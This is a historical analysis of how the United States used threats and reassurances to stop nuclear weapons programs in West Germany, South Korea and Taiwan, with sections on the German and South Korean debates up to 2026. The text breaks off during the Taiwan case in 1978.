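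It is also unclear how much Bonn wanted a bomb of its own. The Wilson Center's *Strategic Gossip* argues that researchers have exaggerated Bonn's willingness to acquire one, partly by treating joint projects with allies as signs of independent ambition. Many West Germans opposed the idea. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *Germany's new old nuclear dilemma*, leading German nuclear physicists rejected nuclear weapons for their country in the Göttingen Manifesto of 1957, and there were mass protests in the same period.

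### Kennedy and the Franco-German treaty

Kennedy was far more worried than Eisenhower about a German bomb. In September 1962 he told the British defense minister, Peter Thorneycroft, that if West Germany started a weapons program the United States "might even have to 'haul out'" of Europe. No other document from these years links a German bomb so plainly to an American withdrawal. Thorneycroft's record shows that Kennedy was willing to consider withdrawing, but it doesn't show that he had told Adenauer so.

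Kennedy made a more direct threat in early 1963. On 14 January de Gaulle vetoed Britain's entry into the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, and a week later he and Adenauer signed a treaty of friendship. Kennedy suspected that de Gaulle might make a deal with Moscow and push the Americans out of Europe. In February he wrote to Adenauer of his "grave concern" that Congress and the public increasingly believed Europe no longer wanted American troops. He warned that their resentment could lead the United States back to isolationism, but promised to do everything he could to prevent this.

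West Germany soon added a preamble to the treaty affirming its loyalty to NATO. Adenauer's defense minister, Kai-Uwe von Hassel, assured Kennedy that the country would not go on any nuclear "adventures", either alone or with France. Schuessler and Shifrinson conclude that the United States put down a Franco-German revolt against its leadership by threatening abandonment.

This is good evidence for Gerzhoy's theory because the warning reached Adenauer, concerned something he could not replace, and came with an assurance. But Kennedy mainly demanded that Bonn side with the United States over France, which is broader than forgoing nuclear weapons. Many West German politicians also put NATO ahead of any European arrangement and had their own reasons to want the preamble.

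Schuessler and Shifrinson provide a useful check on Gerzhoy because they were studying American power in NATO, not the spread of nuclear weapons. But the check is only partly independent, because they and Gerzhoy both draw on the historian Marc Trachtenberg's *A Constructed Peace*. Trachtenberg also claims that Washington helped to replace Adenauer with the more pro-American Ludwig Erhard in October 1963. Lanoszka responds that after the 1961 election, Adenauer's party had already agreed to his departure in order to form a coalition.

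In May 1963 the White House told the CIA and the Atomic Energy Commission to look for evidence of nuclear cooperation between France and West Germany. An intelligence estimate the next month found no sign that Bonn planned an independent nuclear force. If Kennedy's threats stopped a West German weapons program that year, it was one that American intelligence had not detected.

### The Multilateral Force

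Washington also offered West Germany a limited say over nuclear weapons through the Multilateral Force, a proposed NATO fleet armed with nuclear missiles and crewed by several countries. Bonn liked the plan because it would tie American nuclear power to the defense of Europe. According to the Wilson Center, Kennedy told the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, that Washington wanted the fleet partly to make it harder for West Germany to demand its own bomb.

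He was not sure the offer was good enough. Lanoszka quotes his remark that the Germans might think differently once they saw "how little they were getting for their money". But he urged the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, to support the fleet because he thought its failure would eventually push Bonn toward a secret arrangement with France or a bomb of its own.

Britain wanted to keep its own nuclear force, and de Gaulle did not want Western Europe tied more closely to the United States. The Soviet Union objected that German sailors would be handling nuclear weapons. The Soviet diplomat Georgi Kornienko warned that the fleet would expose West Germany to "the nuclear disease". The Soviet position eventually forced President Lyndon Johnson to choose between the fleet and a nonproliferation treaty. His administration quietly gave up on nuclear sharing between late 1964 and early 1965,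 when West Germany was the plan's only committed supporter.

West Germany got a seat in NATO's Nuclear Planning Group instead. Members could obtain information about nuclear weapons and discuss their use, but the group made no decisions.

In his review of Gerzhoy's article, Miller writes that dropping the fleet seems to have badly weakened the American assurance and led West Germany to consider nuclear weapons again. Lanoszka thinks West German leaders were bargaining. They hinted in public that the failure of the fleet would strengthen German nationalism, but privately told American officials that they did not intend to seek a bomb. The hints worked on President Johnson, who feared Germany's future. In December 1964 he warned the new British prime minister, Harold Wilson, that some German 17-year-old might be a "little Hitler" in three years. West Germany's ambiguity gave it leverage over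 the United States even though it had no weapons program.

### Paying for the troops

The link between American troops and German compliance is clearest in the dispute over the troops' foreign exchange costs. These costs rose from $345 million in 1956 to $749 million in 1962, while the United States was losing gold. Washington wanted Bonn to "offset" them by buying American weapons of equal value.

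In October 1963 Secretary of State Dean Rusk publicly promised to keep six divisions in West Germany for as long as they were needed. The day before, he had privately told the West German defense minister that the deployment depended on the payments. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara later told his West German counterpart that he was making no threats, but that the United States could not possibly accept the loss of gold without German help.

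Erhard promised full payment, but in the first year of the 1964 agreement his government paid $267 million of the $1.14 billion due, while it cut taxes and expanded social welfare programs. The dispute contributed to his fall in 1966, which strengthened the politicians who wanted closer ties with France. In the 1967 settlement, Washington let Bonn meet part of its obligation by buying US Treasury bonds, and 35,000 American troops left by agreement.

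Lanoszka sees this as evidence of how weak American leverage was. If Washington could not collect payments by raising doubts about its troops, it would have struggled to force Bonn to renounce nuclear weapons. The comparison is not quite fair to Gerzhoy, though, because Erhard could expect the Americans to tolerate a late payment much more readily than a German bomb.

West Germany did not respond to the 1967 withdrawal with a new weapons project, but this is a limited test of Lanoszka's theory because he expects trouble mainly from large withdrawals that an ally has not agreed to.

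### Signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty

American and Soviet negotiators made a secret breakthrough on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in autumn 1966, which surprised West German leaders, who complained. In an early 1967 memo released by the National Security Archive, an official at the US arms control agency wrote that "we are now victimized by our previous record" of supporting German interests.

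*The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany* (National Security Archive, 1967), an American background paper for Johnson's trip to Adenauer's funeral, attributed Bonn's resistance to an unspoken reluctance to give up access to nuclear weapons forever without progress toward German reunification, which Moscow opposed. West German leaders also feared that inspectors would steal industrial secrets and that the treaty would make their country permanently inferior to Britain and France.

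Washington answered mainly with concessions. American negotiators put some West German suggestions into the draft, according to the summary of the Wilson Center's *The President's Trip to Germany (Chancellor Adenauer's Funeral)* (1967). In a record released by the National Security Archive, Rusk gave assurances that the treaty would not ban delivery systems such as missiles. Lanoszka adds that the superpowers let inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear agency, apply the controls, and limited the treaty to 25 years instead of making it permanent. The United States also accepted that a future federal Europe could have nuclear weapons if Britain or France belonged to it.

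Gerzhoy relies heavily on a conversation in February 1968. Johnson's national security adviser, Walt Rostow, told Rainer Barzel, a senior Christian Democrat, that if West Germany refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built its own bomb, it would "tear apart the Alliance" and might well be destroyed. Lanoszka replies that Bonn had already decided against building a bomb. He adds that Barzel left the threat out of his memo to Chancellor Kurt Georg Kiesinger, and that the Johnson administration had decided to use patient persuasion.

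West German documents from later that year, published in the Wilson Center's *The Federal Republic of Germany and the NPT, 1967-1969*, support Lanoszka. After Soviet forces invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968, Kiesinger asked his diplomats what would happen if West Germany did not sign the treaty. Wilhelm Grewe, the ambassador to NATO, expected "a severe stress test" if Bonn's refusal caused the treaty to fail, but thought the country could get through it. Swidbert Schnippenkötter, the disarmament commissioner, predicted little more than "a certain annoyance" among American Democrats. Both men opposed the treaty and had reason to play down the risks, and a foreign ministry official disagreed with them. But they would probably not have written so calmly if they had thought American troops might leave.

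Other West German leaders worried more about isolation. Lanoszka quotes Egon Bahr, chief adviser to Foreign Minister Willy Brandt, who warned in mid-1968 against straining relations with "our protector, the United States". Kiesinger himself said in 1969 that West Germany could do nothing against a superpower and would have to sign.

Kiesinger still did not sign the treaty, because his coalition was split. Strauss, by then finance minister and leader of the Bavarian conservatives, had told him that he would "fight against" it. Brandt, a Social Democrat, wanted to sign, and argued in July 1968 that the "credibility of our détente policy" depended on it. Détente meant easing tensions with the Soviet Union and its allies, which wanted Bonn's signature as proof that Bonn was sincere.

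After the election of September 1969, Brandt became chancellor in a coalition without the conservatives. His government signed the treaty on 28 November and attached a declaration and a note that set out its conditions. President Richard Nixon's administration had mostly stayed out of the matter. One American document credited the progress to an "absence of pressure", which had reduced emotional resistance in Germany. Parliament ratified the treaty in 1975.

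### How much the threats explain

The combination of threats and assurance that Gerzhoy describes best explains Bonn's retreat in 1963. It also helps explain why West German leaders cared so much about the Multilateral Force, which they saw as a guarantee that the Americans would stay involved. It does not explain the end of the project with France and Italy, which de Gaulle canceled.

Lanoszka better explains why that project began and why Washington had such trouble collecting payments and winning support for the treaty. Despite his doubts about coercion, he thinks West Germany might have started a full weapons program without NATO. On this view, American protection restrained Bonn more by reducing its need for a bomb than by allowing Washington to threaten to withdraw that protection.

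Party politics and détente best explain why West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in November 1969 and not a year earlier. Payne (2026), in *German Nuclear Independence from Washington?*, also writes that the final decision came only with that year's elections. But Kiesinger, whose own party was divided over the treaty, had concluded before the elections that West Germany would eventually have to sign, partly because it depended on the United States and risked isolation from its other allies.

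American threats therefore had a narrower effect than Gerzhoy claims. They helped keep West Germany from following de Gaulle, but there is little evidence that they ended a German weapons program.

### Germany's nuclear debate in 2026

Doubts about American protection have reopened the question of whether Germany should have its own nuclear weapons, which Brandt's signing of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had seemed to settle. A similar debate followed Donald Trump's first election in 2016. *Germany's Nuclear Education* found that a German deterrent had little official support in that debate, and that its few advocates could not explain how it would achieve their goals.

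This time the German government is involved, though it is working with France rather than building its own bomb. In March 2026, at a submarine base in Brittany, President Emmanuel Macron announced a major change in French nuclear doctrine. *France, Germany create panel to advance shared nuclear deterrence plans* (Höller, 2026) reported that month that the two countries had set up a joint nuclear panel. By July, Germany no longer wanted to rely on the United States alone for nuclear deterrence, according to *Deutschland und Frankreich starten Atom-Kooperation* (Tageblatt, 2026).

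South China Morning Post's *France and Germany reach nuclear deal as Europe builds up defences* (2026) reported that France and Germany reached a nuclear agreement that month. n-tv's *Bundeswehr nimmt erstmals an französischer Nuklearübung teil* (2026) described plans for German soldiers to join a French nuclear exercise for the first time, providing conventional support. A nuclear-capable French Rafale jet also spent time at the German air base at Nörvenich, according to Höller's *Backed by France, Macron sees Germany as nuclear-deterrence 'vanguard' in Europe* (2026).

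Germany has responded to doubts about Washington by turning to Paris, as it did in 1957. The American response is very different from Kennedy's in 1963. Höller's March article reported that a top Pentagon official's comments suggested the Trump administration tacitly supported Franco-German cooperation. The administration wants Europe to do more for its own defense, so it has little reason to threaten to withdraw protection over such cooperation.

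Germany's new arrangement also carries a risk of abandonment. *Macron's Nuclear Gamble* (Jaques-Apke and Wojtowicz, 2026) describes Macron as trying to build a European deterrent faster than French politics can undo it. Germany still needs American forces for other tasks. In an October parliamentary notice, *Stärkung des „europäischen Pfeilers" in der Nato* (Bundestag, 2026), the government lists air transport, long-range precision strikes and air defense among the essential American contributions to NATO.

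The government has not renounced the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In late November it told parliament that France and Germany fully meet their obligations under the treaty, according to the Bundestag's *Verpflichtungen nach Nichtverbreitungsvertrag (NVV)* (2026).

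## South Korea: the canceled French reprocessing plant, 1970 to 1982

South Korea was much more exposed to American pressure than West Germany was. American-led forces had driven the North Korean army out of the country in the Korean War, and more than 50,000 American troops were still there in the 1960s. The United States commanded the South Korean armed forces in peace and war. The country had also just begun to industrialize. Its president, Park Chung-hee, started a nuclear weapons program anyway.

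### The troop withdrawal and Project 890

Park thought he had an understanding with Washington that the United States would not cut its forces in Korea while about 50,000 South Koreans were fighting alongside the Americans in Vietnam. North Korea had become more aggressive. In January 1968 its commandos tried to kill Park at his residence, the Blue House, and its patrol boats captured an American ship, the USS *Pueblo*. President Lyndon Johnson's envoy, Cyrus Vance, refused to promise Park an automatic American response to another serious raid.

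In August 1969 President Richard Nixon told Park that "we will not reduce commitments". Within months he told Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, that it was time to cut the American presence in Korea by half. In March 1970 the administration decided to remove one of the two infantry divisions by the middle of 1971. Lanoszka puts the reduction at from 61,000 troops to 40,000. Park called the news a "profound shock" and asked for a five-year delay. Vice President Spiro Agnew made matters worse that August by telling reporters in Seoul that all American troops would leave within five years.

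Park's next steps are hard to reconcile with the State Department's official history, *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1969–1976*, which describes the withdrawal as accomplished "with limited damage to bilateral goodwill". In August 1970 his government set up two agencies to study whether South Korea could develop nuclear weapons. By 1972 it was devoting scientists, soldiers and factories to a secret program called Project 890.

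No known document shows Park giving the withdrawal as his reason, and Burr notes that South Korean records of his decision may not exist. But the timing fits that explanation, and Han's *South Korea and Nuclear Weapons* (2020) also describes the program as a response to Nixon's plan. Lanoszka points out that North Korea had been hostile for years without prompting a South Korean bomb program, and that the number of American nuclear weapons in the South stayed the same while the number of American troops fell by a third.

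South Korea needed foreign help to make plutonium. By 1974 it had contracts with the French company Saint-Gobain to design the reprocessing plant and with the Belgian company Belgonucléaire for facilities to make fuel containing plutonium. It also wanted reactors from Canada. The Korea Times (2008) reported that a South Korean ambassador had estimated in a letter that Canadian reactors could yield three to six nuclear weapons a year, unless the country was subject to international controls.

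### How Washington found out

The US embassy in Seoul first warned in July 1974 that senior South Korean defense planners wanted the bomb, based on little more than what it called a "visceral feeling". By November, Kissinger's staff had more evidence. Park had told Korean journalists that he had ordered scientists to build atomic bombs by 1977, and South Korea was negotiating for the French plant. A French diplomat then confirmed the negotiations to an American official. The National Security Archive's *Stopping Korea from Going Nuclear, Part II* (2017) credits the discovery of the program to Richard Lawless, a CIA officer who noted in early 1975 that "something is clearly afoot".

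The November report said South Korea could have a weapon by 1980 if it broke its safeguards, while a US intelligence study two months later said it could have weapons and missiles within ten years. The United States and Canada wanted to avoid a repeat of May 1974, when India tested a nuclear device using a reactor from Canada. In March 1975 the State Department told the embassy that its aim was "to inhibit to the fullest possible extent" any South Korean nuclear explosive capability, and the ambassador, Richard Sneider, advised against "pussy-footing".

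### Suppliers and lenders, 1975

Canada secured South Korea's ratification of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States had also been pressing for it, but Canada was selling the power reactors and made ratification a condition of the sale. According to a Canadian diplomat, Park agreed "largely because of Canadian pressure". South Korea ratified the treaty in April 1975, the same month that the fall of South Vietnam gave Park new reason to doubt American promises.

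In June Washington told Seoul that the two countries' existing nuclear agreement gave the United States a veto over reprocessing fuel from American-supplied reactors. Seoul accepted this within weeks. Canada negotiated a similar veto for the reactors it supplied, so the French plant would have had very little fuel it could lawfully process.

France did not resist canceling the sale either. One of its nuclear officials, Bertrand Goldschmidt, told the Americans that there was little money in reprocessing sales. Lodal and Elliott reported that Paris would not object if Saint-Gobain recovered the roughly $4 million it had spent. But the French would not cancel the sale themselves at this stage, so the Americans had to persuade Park to do so.

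The main American threat concerned financing for Kori-2, South Korea's second US-built power reactor. The Export-Import Bank, a US government agency that helps foreigners buy American goods, had been important to South Korea's reactor purchases from the start. Multinational Monitor (1982) quotes a 1969 letter in which the president of Westinghouse, the reactor's manufacturer, said the bank's interest had encouraged South Korea to award his company the first Kori reactor. For Kori-2, the bank proposed a $132 million loan and $117 million in guarantees.

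Congress was already holding up the loan. Thomas Rees, who chaired the responsible House subcommittee, wrote to the bank in June 1975 that his members would "likely find it most inadvisable to proceed with the financing" unless South Korea promised not to acquire a reprocessing plant. His letter is attached to the State Department memo that Lodal and Elliott reviewed. The letter made the American threat easier to believe, because Congress could block the loan even if President Gerald Ford's administration wanted to give way. American diplomats could also present the risk to the loan as a result of congressional opposition rather than as a punishment.

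### From refusal to cancellation

Kissinger, by now secretary of state, hesitated over the summer. His officials wondered whether he feared putting "undue pressure on an already uncertain ally". He eventually agreed to approach the South Koreans, and Sneider asked them to cancel the plant.

The South Koreans refused in September, even after Sneider warned them about the loan. They wanted to know why Japan could buy a much larger French plant when they could not buy a small one. Sneider reported that this difference "clearly sticks in Korea's craw". He answered that Japan "was not on the DMZ", the demilitarized zone between the two Koreas, where the reactions of China, the Soviet Union and North Korea had to be considered. On 23 October the acting foreign minister, Lho Shing-yong, told him that canceling the contract was impossible at that stage.

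American officials disagreed about what to do next. In a cable released by the National Security Archive, Sneider said he was reluctant to force a "major confrontation with Park". He suggested asking for a delay of two or three years and letting Park know that Washington understood his interest in a later nuclear option. The State Department's science bureau questioned how far the United States could legitimately press a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to give up a small plant with plausible civilian uses.

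Habib and Lord wanted more pressure. In November they told Kissinger that there was "an element of bluff" in Seoul's position and that the South Koreans seemed to expect Washington to back down. They proposed warning Seoul explicitly that if the plant went ahead, the administration would withdraw its request to Congress for the $249 million, and future government cooperation on nuclear energy would be at risk. Even then, the United States would still honor its existing fuel contracts and would not stop all private nuclear trade. Habib and Lord also recognized that American leverage was weaker if South Korea could buy reactors elsewhere, and French companies were already discussing reactor sales with Seoul.

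Kissinger approved the tougher approach on 2 December. A South Korean vice minister responded by asking for details of the civilian nuclear help the United States might offer instead. US officials could not tell whether Seoul was preparing to give in or stalling. On 19 December, Kissinger cabled Sneider not to get drawn into technical talks and, if Seoul would not agree to cancel, to ask Park whether he would proceed "over the profound objections of the US" (State Department, *ROK Nuclear Reprocessing*, 1975). If Park canceled, the Americans would explore helping South Korea make ordinary reactor fuel, and Kissinger was willing to consider a "face-saving quid". But Kissinger wanted a commitment to cancel before discussing the details.

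Seoul gave up the plant in January 1976.

### Did money or military protection matter more?

The best-documented threat was financial and technological. South Korea stood to lose $249 million in financing for a reactor it badly wanted, and Congress could withhold the money by not acting. South Korea had imported less than 10 percent of its energy before industrialization but over 50 percent by the early 1970s, and nuclear power was supposed to reduce that dependence. Risking the reactor financing for a reprocessing plant on which the French had spent about $4 million made little sense unless Park valued the bomb very highly.

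The timing complicates this explanation, because Seoul knew about the danger to the loan when it refused in September and October. Something else must have changed by January. Park may have stopped believing the Americans were bluffing, realized that Canada and France would not help him escape the pressure, or begun to worry about the alliance.

In their memo, Habib and Lord ruled out "threats to our political and security relationship". But their talking points included a warning that a South Korean ability to produce plutonium "could seriously affect our political and security relationships". An American official could read this as a prediction, but Park may have heard a threat, less than a year after the fall of Saigon. Sneider went further, asking a senior official whether South Korea would jeopardize its "vital partnership" with the United States, including on security.

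The evidence for an open threat to end the alliance is weaker. In some accounts, Kissinger threatened to withdraw the American security commitment, but Lanoszka points out that these accounts rest on interviews conducted long afterward. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld reportedly warned of a review of the whole relationship in May 1976, but Seoul had given up the plant four months earlier, so his warning cannot explain the decision. The British ambassador's note of Sneider's orders is better evidence because the ambassador wrote it closer to the time, but those orders covered only economic aid and nuclear weapons, not the troops. Records of some important meetings in the final weeks remain closed, so better evidence may yet appear.

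The administration mostly used the troops to reassure Park. Ford had told him in November 1974 that they would stay. Kissinger later blocked a Pentagon plan to restructure American forces in Korea because it would send the wrong signal to Seoul and Pyongyang. This fits Lanoszka's theory better than Gerzhoy's, since the explicit threats were economic and the promises were military. But the alliance probably made the economic threats more serious. According to the Nautilus Institute's study of a 1978 CIA report, Park ended the French talks to avoid friction with his protector.

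Park may also have been holding out for better terms, as some scholars believe. The vice minister's questions in December and Kissinger's suspicion that Seoul was trying "to extract increasing US commitments" are both consistent with that. If so, the American threats still mattered, because they gave Park a reason to settle. Reactor finance was back under discussion by September 1979. Nautilus Institute's *Loan Application for Korea Nuclear Units 7&8* (2012) contains Export-Import Bank papers from that month for two more reactors.

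### Carter's withdrawal plan

Jimmy Carter nearly undid this settlement. During the 1976 presidential campaign he promised to withdraw American forces from South Korea, partly because he disliked supporting a government as repressive as Park's. About 40,000 troops were still there. His White House did not want an analysis of the probable consequences, and in May 1977 he ordered the ground forces out by 1982, with at least 6,000 troops to leave by late 1978.

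Park reacted before the order came. In November 1976, the month of Carter's election, he told his senior economic adviser to develop the nuclear industry fully "without making much noise". In December his government founded an institute for research on reprocessing and nuclear fuel. According to the CIA report, Park suspended the weapons program the same month. The two decisions make sense together as nuclear hedging, in which South Korea would stop designing a bomb for the time being but keep learning how to make the material for one.

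South Korean officials also hinted in public that they might reconsider. The foreign minister told legislators that a sovereign state could make its own judgment if its security required it. In mid-1977 a nuclear scientist suggested to Sneider that the United States could prevent a South Korean weapons program by giving South Korea the same nuclear umbrella as Japan. Sneider was astonished, because South Korea already had the umbrella. But his Korean contacts saw the American nuclear weapons on their soil as their protection, and expected at least some of them to leave with the troops.

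Carter wanted Park to know that "any move to produce nuclear weapons would terminate our security relationship". This is the most explicit threat of abandonment in the South Korean case, but Lanoszka considers it empty because Carter was already planning to withdraw US troops. A protector gains little leverage by threatening a withdrawal it has already announced. Carter eventually dropped the plan after American generals, diplomats, leading members of Congress and Asian allies opposed it and North Korea's forces appeared to be growing stronger.

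### How complete the success was

The CIA reported in June 1978 that some South Korean nuclear researchers still wanted "to keep Seoul's nuclear option open". After Park was assassinated in October 1979, General Chun Doo-hwan seized power. According to Han, Chun closed the institutes working on nuclear weapons and missiles in 1982. Even so, South Korean scientists broke the country's safeguards obligations in the early 1980s with experiments on separating plutonium. These experiments show that canceling the French plant did not end all the suspect work, but they were hardly a hidden bomb program, since the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded in 2004 that the quantities of material in South Korea's undeclared experiments were not significant.

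In July 1975 the State Department had predicted that Park would continue "probably on a more covert and delayed basis" even if the approach succeeded. Kim Chul, who led the reprocessing project, never gave up on it. Time's *Radioactive Slips* reported that he was keeping the only known copy of the blueprints on a shelf in his study.

Lanoszka also objects that South Korea was an easy target. The program was "largely aspirational" in 1974. A later US intelligence estimate described its weapon designers as physicists helped by an explosives technician. South Korea had no plutonium plant yet, so it only had to cancel a contract, and it relied on foreign companies for the most important equipment. Washington would have found it much harder to stop a country that could build the plant itself.

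This limits what the case proves about American leverage, but the result still matters. The United States denied Park his most direct route to bomb material when his program was young enough to stop easily. It did not remove his reasons for wanting a bomb, which grew stronger whenever American troops looked likely to leave.

### The South Korean debate since 2023

South Korea could now build the plant itself. Burr cites 2016 estimates that the country would need six to 18 months to make a nuclear weapon. Einhorn (2013), in *U.S.-ROK Civil Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*, recalled that nuclear cooperation began as "a one-way street", with American companies supplying the equipment and technology, but said the relationship had been "completely transformed". Energy Innovation Reform Project's *A Framework for US–Republic of Korea Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) treats the two countries as partners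 in selling reactors to others and recommends joint ventures.

Washington kept some legal control over South Korean enrichment and reprocessing. In talks to replace the two countries' 1970s nuclear agreement, South Korea wanted advance consent to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel that was subject to American conditions. The Arms Control Association called American resistance to this the main obstacle in the talks. The 2015 agreement created a joint commission to consider enrichment but did not give Seoul advance consent.

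Most South Koreans say they want their country to have nuclear weapons. In a Chicago Council on Global Affairs poll published in 2022, 71 percent supported a national nuclear weapons program, and the Asan Institute, a think tank in Seoul, found 76 percent support in 2025. North Korea had no nuclear weapons when Park was president, but it has them now, along with missiles that may be able to reach American cities. That makes it harder to believe that an American president would use nuclear weapons to defend Seoul. In January 2023, President Yoon Suk Yeol said that South Korea might acquire its own nuclear weapons if the threat worsened.

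The United States responded with the Washington Declaration, which Yoon and President Joe Biden issued that April. The United States promised to consult South Korea more closely on nuclear planning through a new Nuclear Consultative Group, and to send a submarine armed with nuclear missiles to visit the country. South Korea reaffirmed its commitment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. As in 1975, South Korea showed restraint and the United States reassured it about its defense, but this time Washington made no public threat to withhold money or technology.

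President Donald Trump's administration has moved away from the old American position on nuclear fuel. In a joint statement of November 2025, the United States supported "the process that will lead to" civilian uranium enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, subject to the nuclear agreement and American law. It also approved South Korea's plan to build nuclear-powered attack submarines and said it would work with Seoul on ways to obtain fuel for them. Such submarines need not carry nuclear weapons, but enrichment would bring South Korea closer to being able to build a bomb, even if every plant stayed under inspection. The statement accompanied a trade deal in which South Korea promised to invest $350 billion in the United States, including $150 billion for shipbuilding, so Seoul had something to offer that Park did not.

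The Export-Import Bank has returned to the Korean nuclear trade. *Fueling America's Allies*, an announcement by the American enrichment company General Matter, reports that the bank signed letters of interest for up to $4.2 billion to finance sales of American-enriched uranium to Japan and South Korea. The letters do not commit the bank to lend. If the sales go ahead, South Korean reactors will depend more on American fuel. That would restore some of Washington's old leverage, though a South Korean enrichment plant would reduce it again.

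## Taiwan: a weapons program stopped twice, 1966 to 1988

Taiwan, like South Korea, was an American ally facing a communist rival that claimed its territory, but Taiwan's rival had nuclear weapons. The Nationalist government had retreated to the island in 1949 after losing the Chinese civil war and still called itself the Republic of China. After mainland China's first nuclear test in October 1964, President Chiang Kai-shek's government doubted that American nuclear forces would deter an attack.

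In June 1966 Hsu Cho-yun, a history professor with good contacts in the security bureaucracy, told the US embassy that Chiang was the driving force behind a nuclear weapons project. The military's Chungshan institute ran it. According to the embassy's report, a vice minister of defense thought the project "impractical", but Chiang insisted on it. *New Archival Evidence on Taiwanese "Nuclear Intentions", 1966-1976* (Burr, 1999) helped make the report public.

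Taiwan first tried to buy a heavy-water reactor from the West German company Siemens, probably as part of a $140 million weapons plan. Such reactors run on natural uranium and produce plutonium efficiently. The US embassy in Taipei wanted to block the sale, but the State Department decided in March 1967 that it could not object in good faith if international inspectors had access to the reactor. Chiang's science adviser, the physicist Wu Ta-you, helped stop the plan. In *A Footnote to the History of Our Country's "Nuclear Energy" Policies*, Wu (1988) recalled giving Chiang a critical evaluation of it that summer. According to Burr, Wu persuaded Chiang that the plan cost too much and would lead to a confrontation with the United States.

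### Civilian cover

Taiwan signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. The next year Canada sold Taiwan's Institute for Nuclear Energy Research (INER) a 40-megawatt research reactor, which started up in 1973 under international inspection. The reactor was the same model that India used for its 1974 nuclear test.

INER was supposed to do civilian research, but the military controlled it. The US embassy reported in February 1973 that Taiwan considered INER's reactor a military secret and that an admiral was in charge of it. The reactor had no research program, which puzzled Chinese and foreign observers. *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Weapons Program*, by the Institute for Science and International Security, calls the reactor the central feature of the weapons effort.

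Taiwan still needed a way to extract plutonium from the reactor's spent fuel. INER was building a small "hot lab" for this, which a Taiwanese official said would produce about 300 grams a year. At that rate, collecting enough for one Nagasaki-type bomb would have taken about twenty years, so a serious weapons program required a bigger plant.

Taiwan tried to buy a reprocessing plant from several countries. President Richard Nixon's administration vetoed an American sale in 1969. In June 1972 the IAEA's chief inspector, Rudolph Rometsch, warned American diplomats that Taiwan was negotiating with Saint-Gobain, the French company that later designed a plant for South Korea. According to the State Department's *Nuclear Safeguards in ROC* (1972), a Taiwanese ambassador had also hinted that some suppliers would not insist on inspections.

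That November, a US intelligence estimate concluded that Taiwan intended to develop the ability to make and test a nuclear device but would probably not build a stockpile, because doing so could provoke Beijing and alienate Washington. Seeking the ability to build weapons without stockpiling them is a form of nuclear hedging.

The most serious negotiations were with Uhde, a West German company. Van Doren (1972), in *Background Materials on US Policy Toward a ROC Reprocessing Plant*, a memo from the US arms control agency, argued that the reprocessing plant made no economic sense because Taiwan's power reactors would have no spent fuel to reprocess until 1978. Taiwan's first four power reactors would eventually produce enough plutonium for more than 50 weapons a year, although the plutonium would be of lower quality than weapon designers prefer. Van Doren also worried that China would acquire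 the plant if it took Taiwan.

The United States pressed both the buyer and the seller. In January 1973 the American ambassador in Taipei warned Foreign Minister Shen Chang-huan that the plant could endanger Taiwan's nuclear power industry and its wider economy. Uhde withdrew under pressure from the West German foreign ministry, and on 8 February Shen said Taiwan had decided not to buy the plant. Burr leaves open whether Taipei would have given up the purchase if Uhde had still been willing to sell.

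By October, Taiwan was talking to Belgian and French companies. An American study team told Shen that nuclear cooperation was at risk, and he replied that his government had "definitely dropped" the idea of a reprocessing plant. The US embassy's second-ranking diplomat, William Gleysteen, wrote that he could not guarantee it.

### The confrontation of 1976 and 1977

Gleysteen's doubts were justified. In mid-1976 American embassies in Europe saw signs of new negotiations for a plant, and Rometsch's inspection of INER raised suspicions of secret reprocessing work. *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr 2007) describes how the State Department then took the matter to Premier Chiang Ching-kuo, who had succeeded his father as Taiwan's leader the year before.

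In September the American ambassador, Leonard Unger, demanded that "no reprocessing take place on Taiwan". Chiang tried to blur the issue, but his government promised to "henceforth not engage in any activities relating to reprocessing" and publicly renounced nuclear weapons. Chiang also offered to pay for American scientists to live in Taiwan and work anywhere in its nuclear program.

Washington was trying to improve relations with Beijing, and a Taiwanese bomb could have ruined them. This gave it a reason to press Taiwan hard that was largely separate from its general policy on nuclear weapons. Levin's State Department memo from that autumn, *PRC LO Comment on Taiwan Nuclear Development*, reports that a Chinese diplomat accused the United States of helping Taiwan's weapons program and said China would hold Washington responsible if Taiwan got the bomb.

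Within four months of Chiang's promise, the State Department learned that INER was in contact with a Dutch company about reprocessing technology. An American team inspected the island's nuclear sites in January 1977. When the team explained what research Washington would no longer accept, INER's leaders "sat in deep silence for several minutes". Unger thought the team's report confirmed that INER had a part in an apparent government decision to acquire the ability to make a nuclear explosive.

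In March an informant, probably an IAEA inspector, told an American official about an opening in the reactor's spent-fuel pond that the inspection system did not cover. Someone could have removed fuel through it without the inspectors knowing. The inspectors had found no missing fuel, but the discovery persuaded President Jimmy Carter's new administration that promises were not enough.

Unger took a list of demands to Chiang on 28 March. Taiwan was to do the following:

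- place all present and future nuclear facilities under its nuclear agreement with the United States
- end all work on reprocessing, enrichment and heavy-water production
- suspend the research reactor and transfer its plutonium to the United States
- avoid anything else that Washington, after consulting Taipei, judged useful for a nuclear explosive.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not require anything like this. Taiwan accepted the US demands on 12 April with one minor exception about notifying the IAEA, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. When Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, reported that the crackdown had worked, Carter wrote "Good" in the margin.

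By early May, Taiwan had closed the hot lab, ended the Dutch deal and stopped the reactor. Most of INER's staff heard only that the reactor was down for routine maintenance. Taipei had an immediate reason to cooperate, because Victor Cheng, a senior Taiwanese nuclear official, was due in Washington that month to discuss the license for the island's first nuclear power station.

### The threat to end nuclear exports

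The reactor restarted in 1978 under American conditions. Another dispute began that July, when an American team visiting the Chungshan institute found research on laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium. The institute's director, a general, had not wanted the team to visit.

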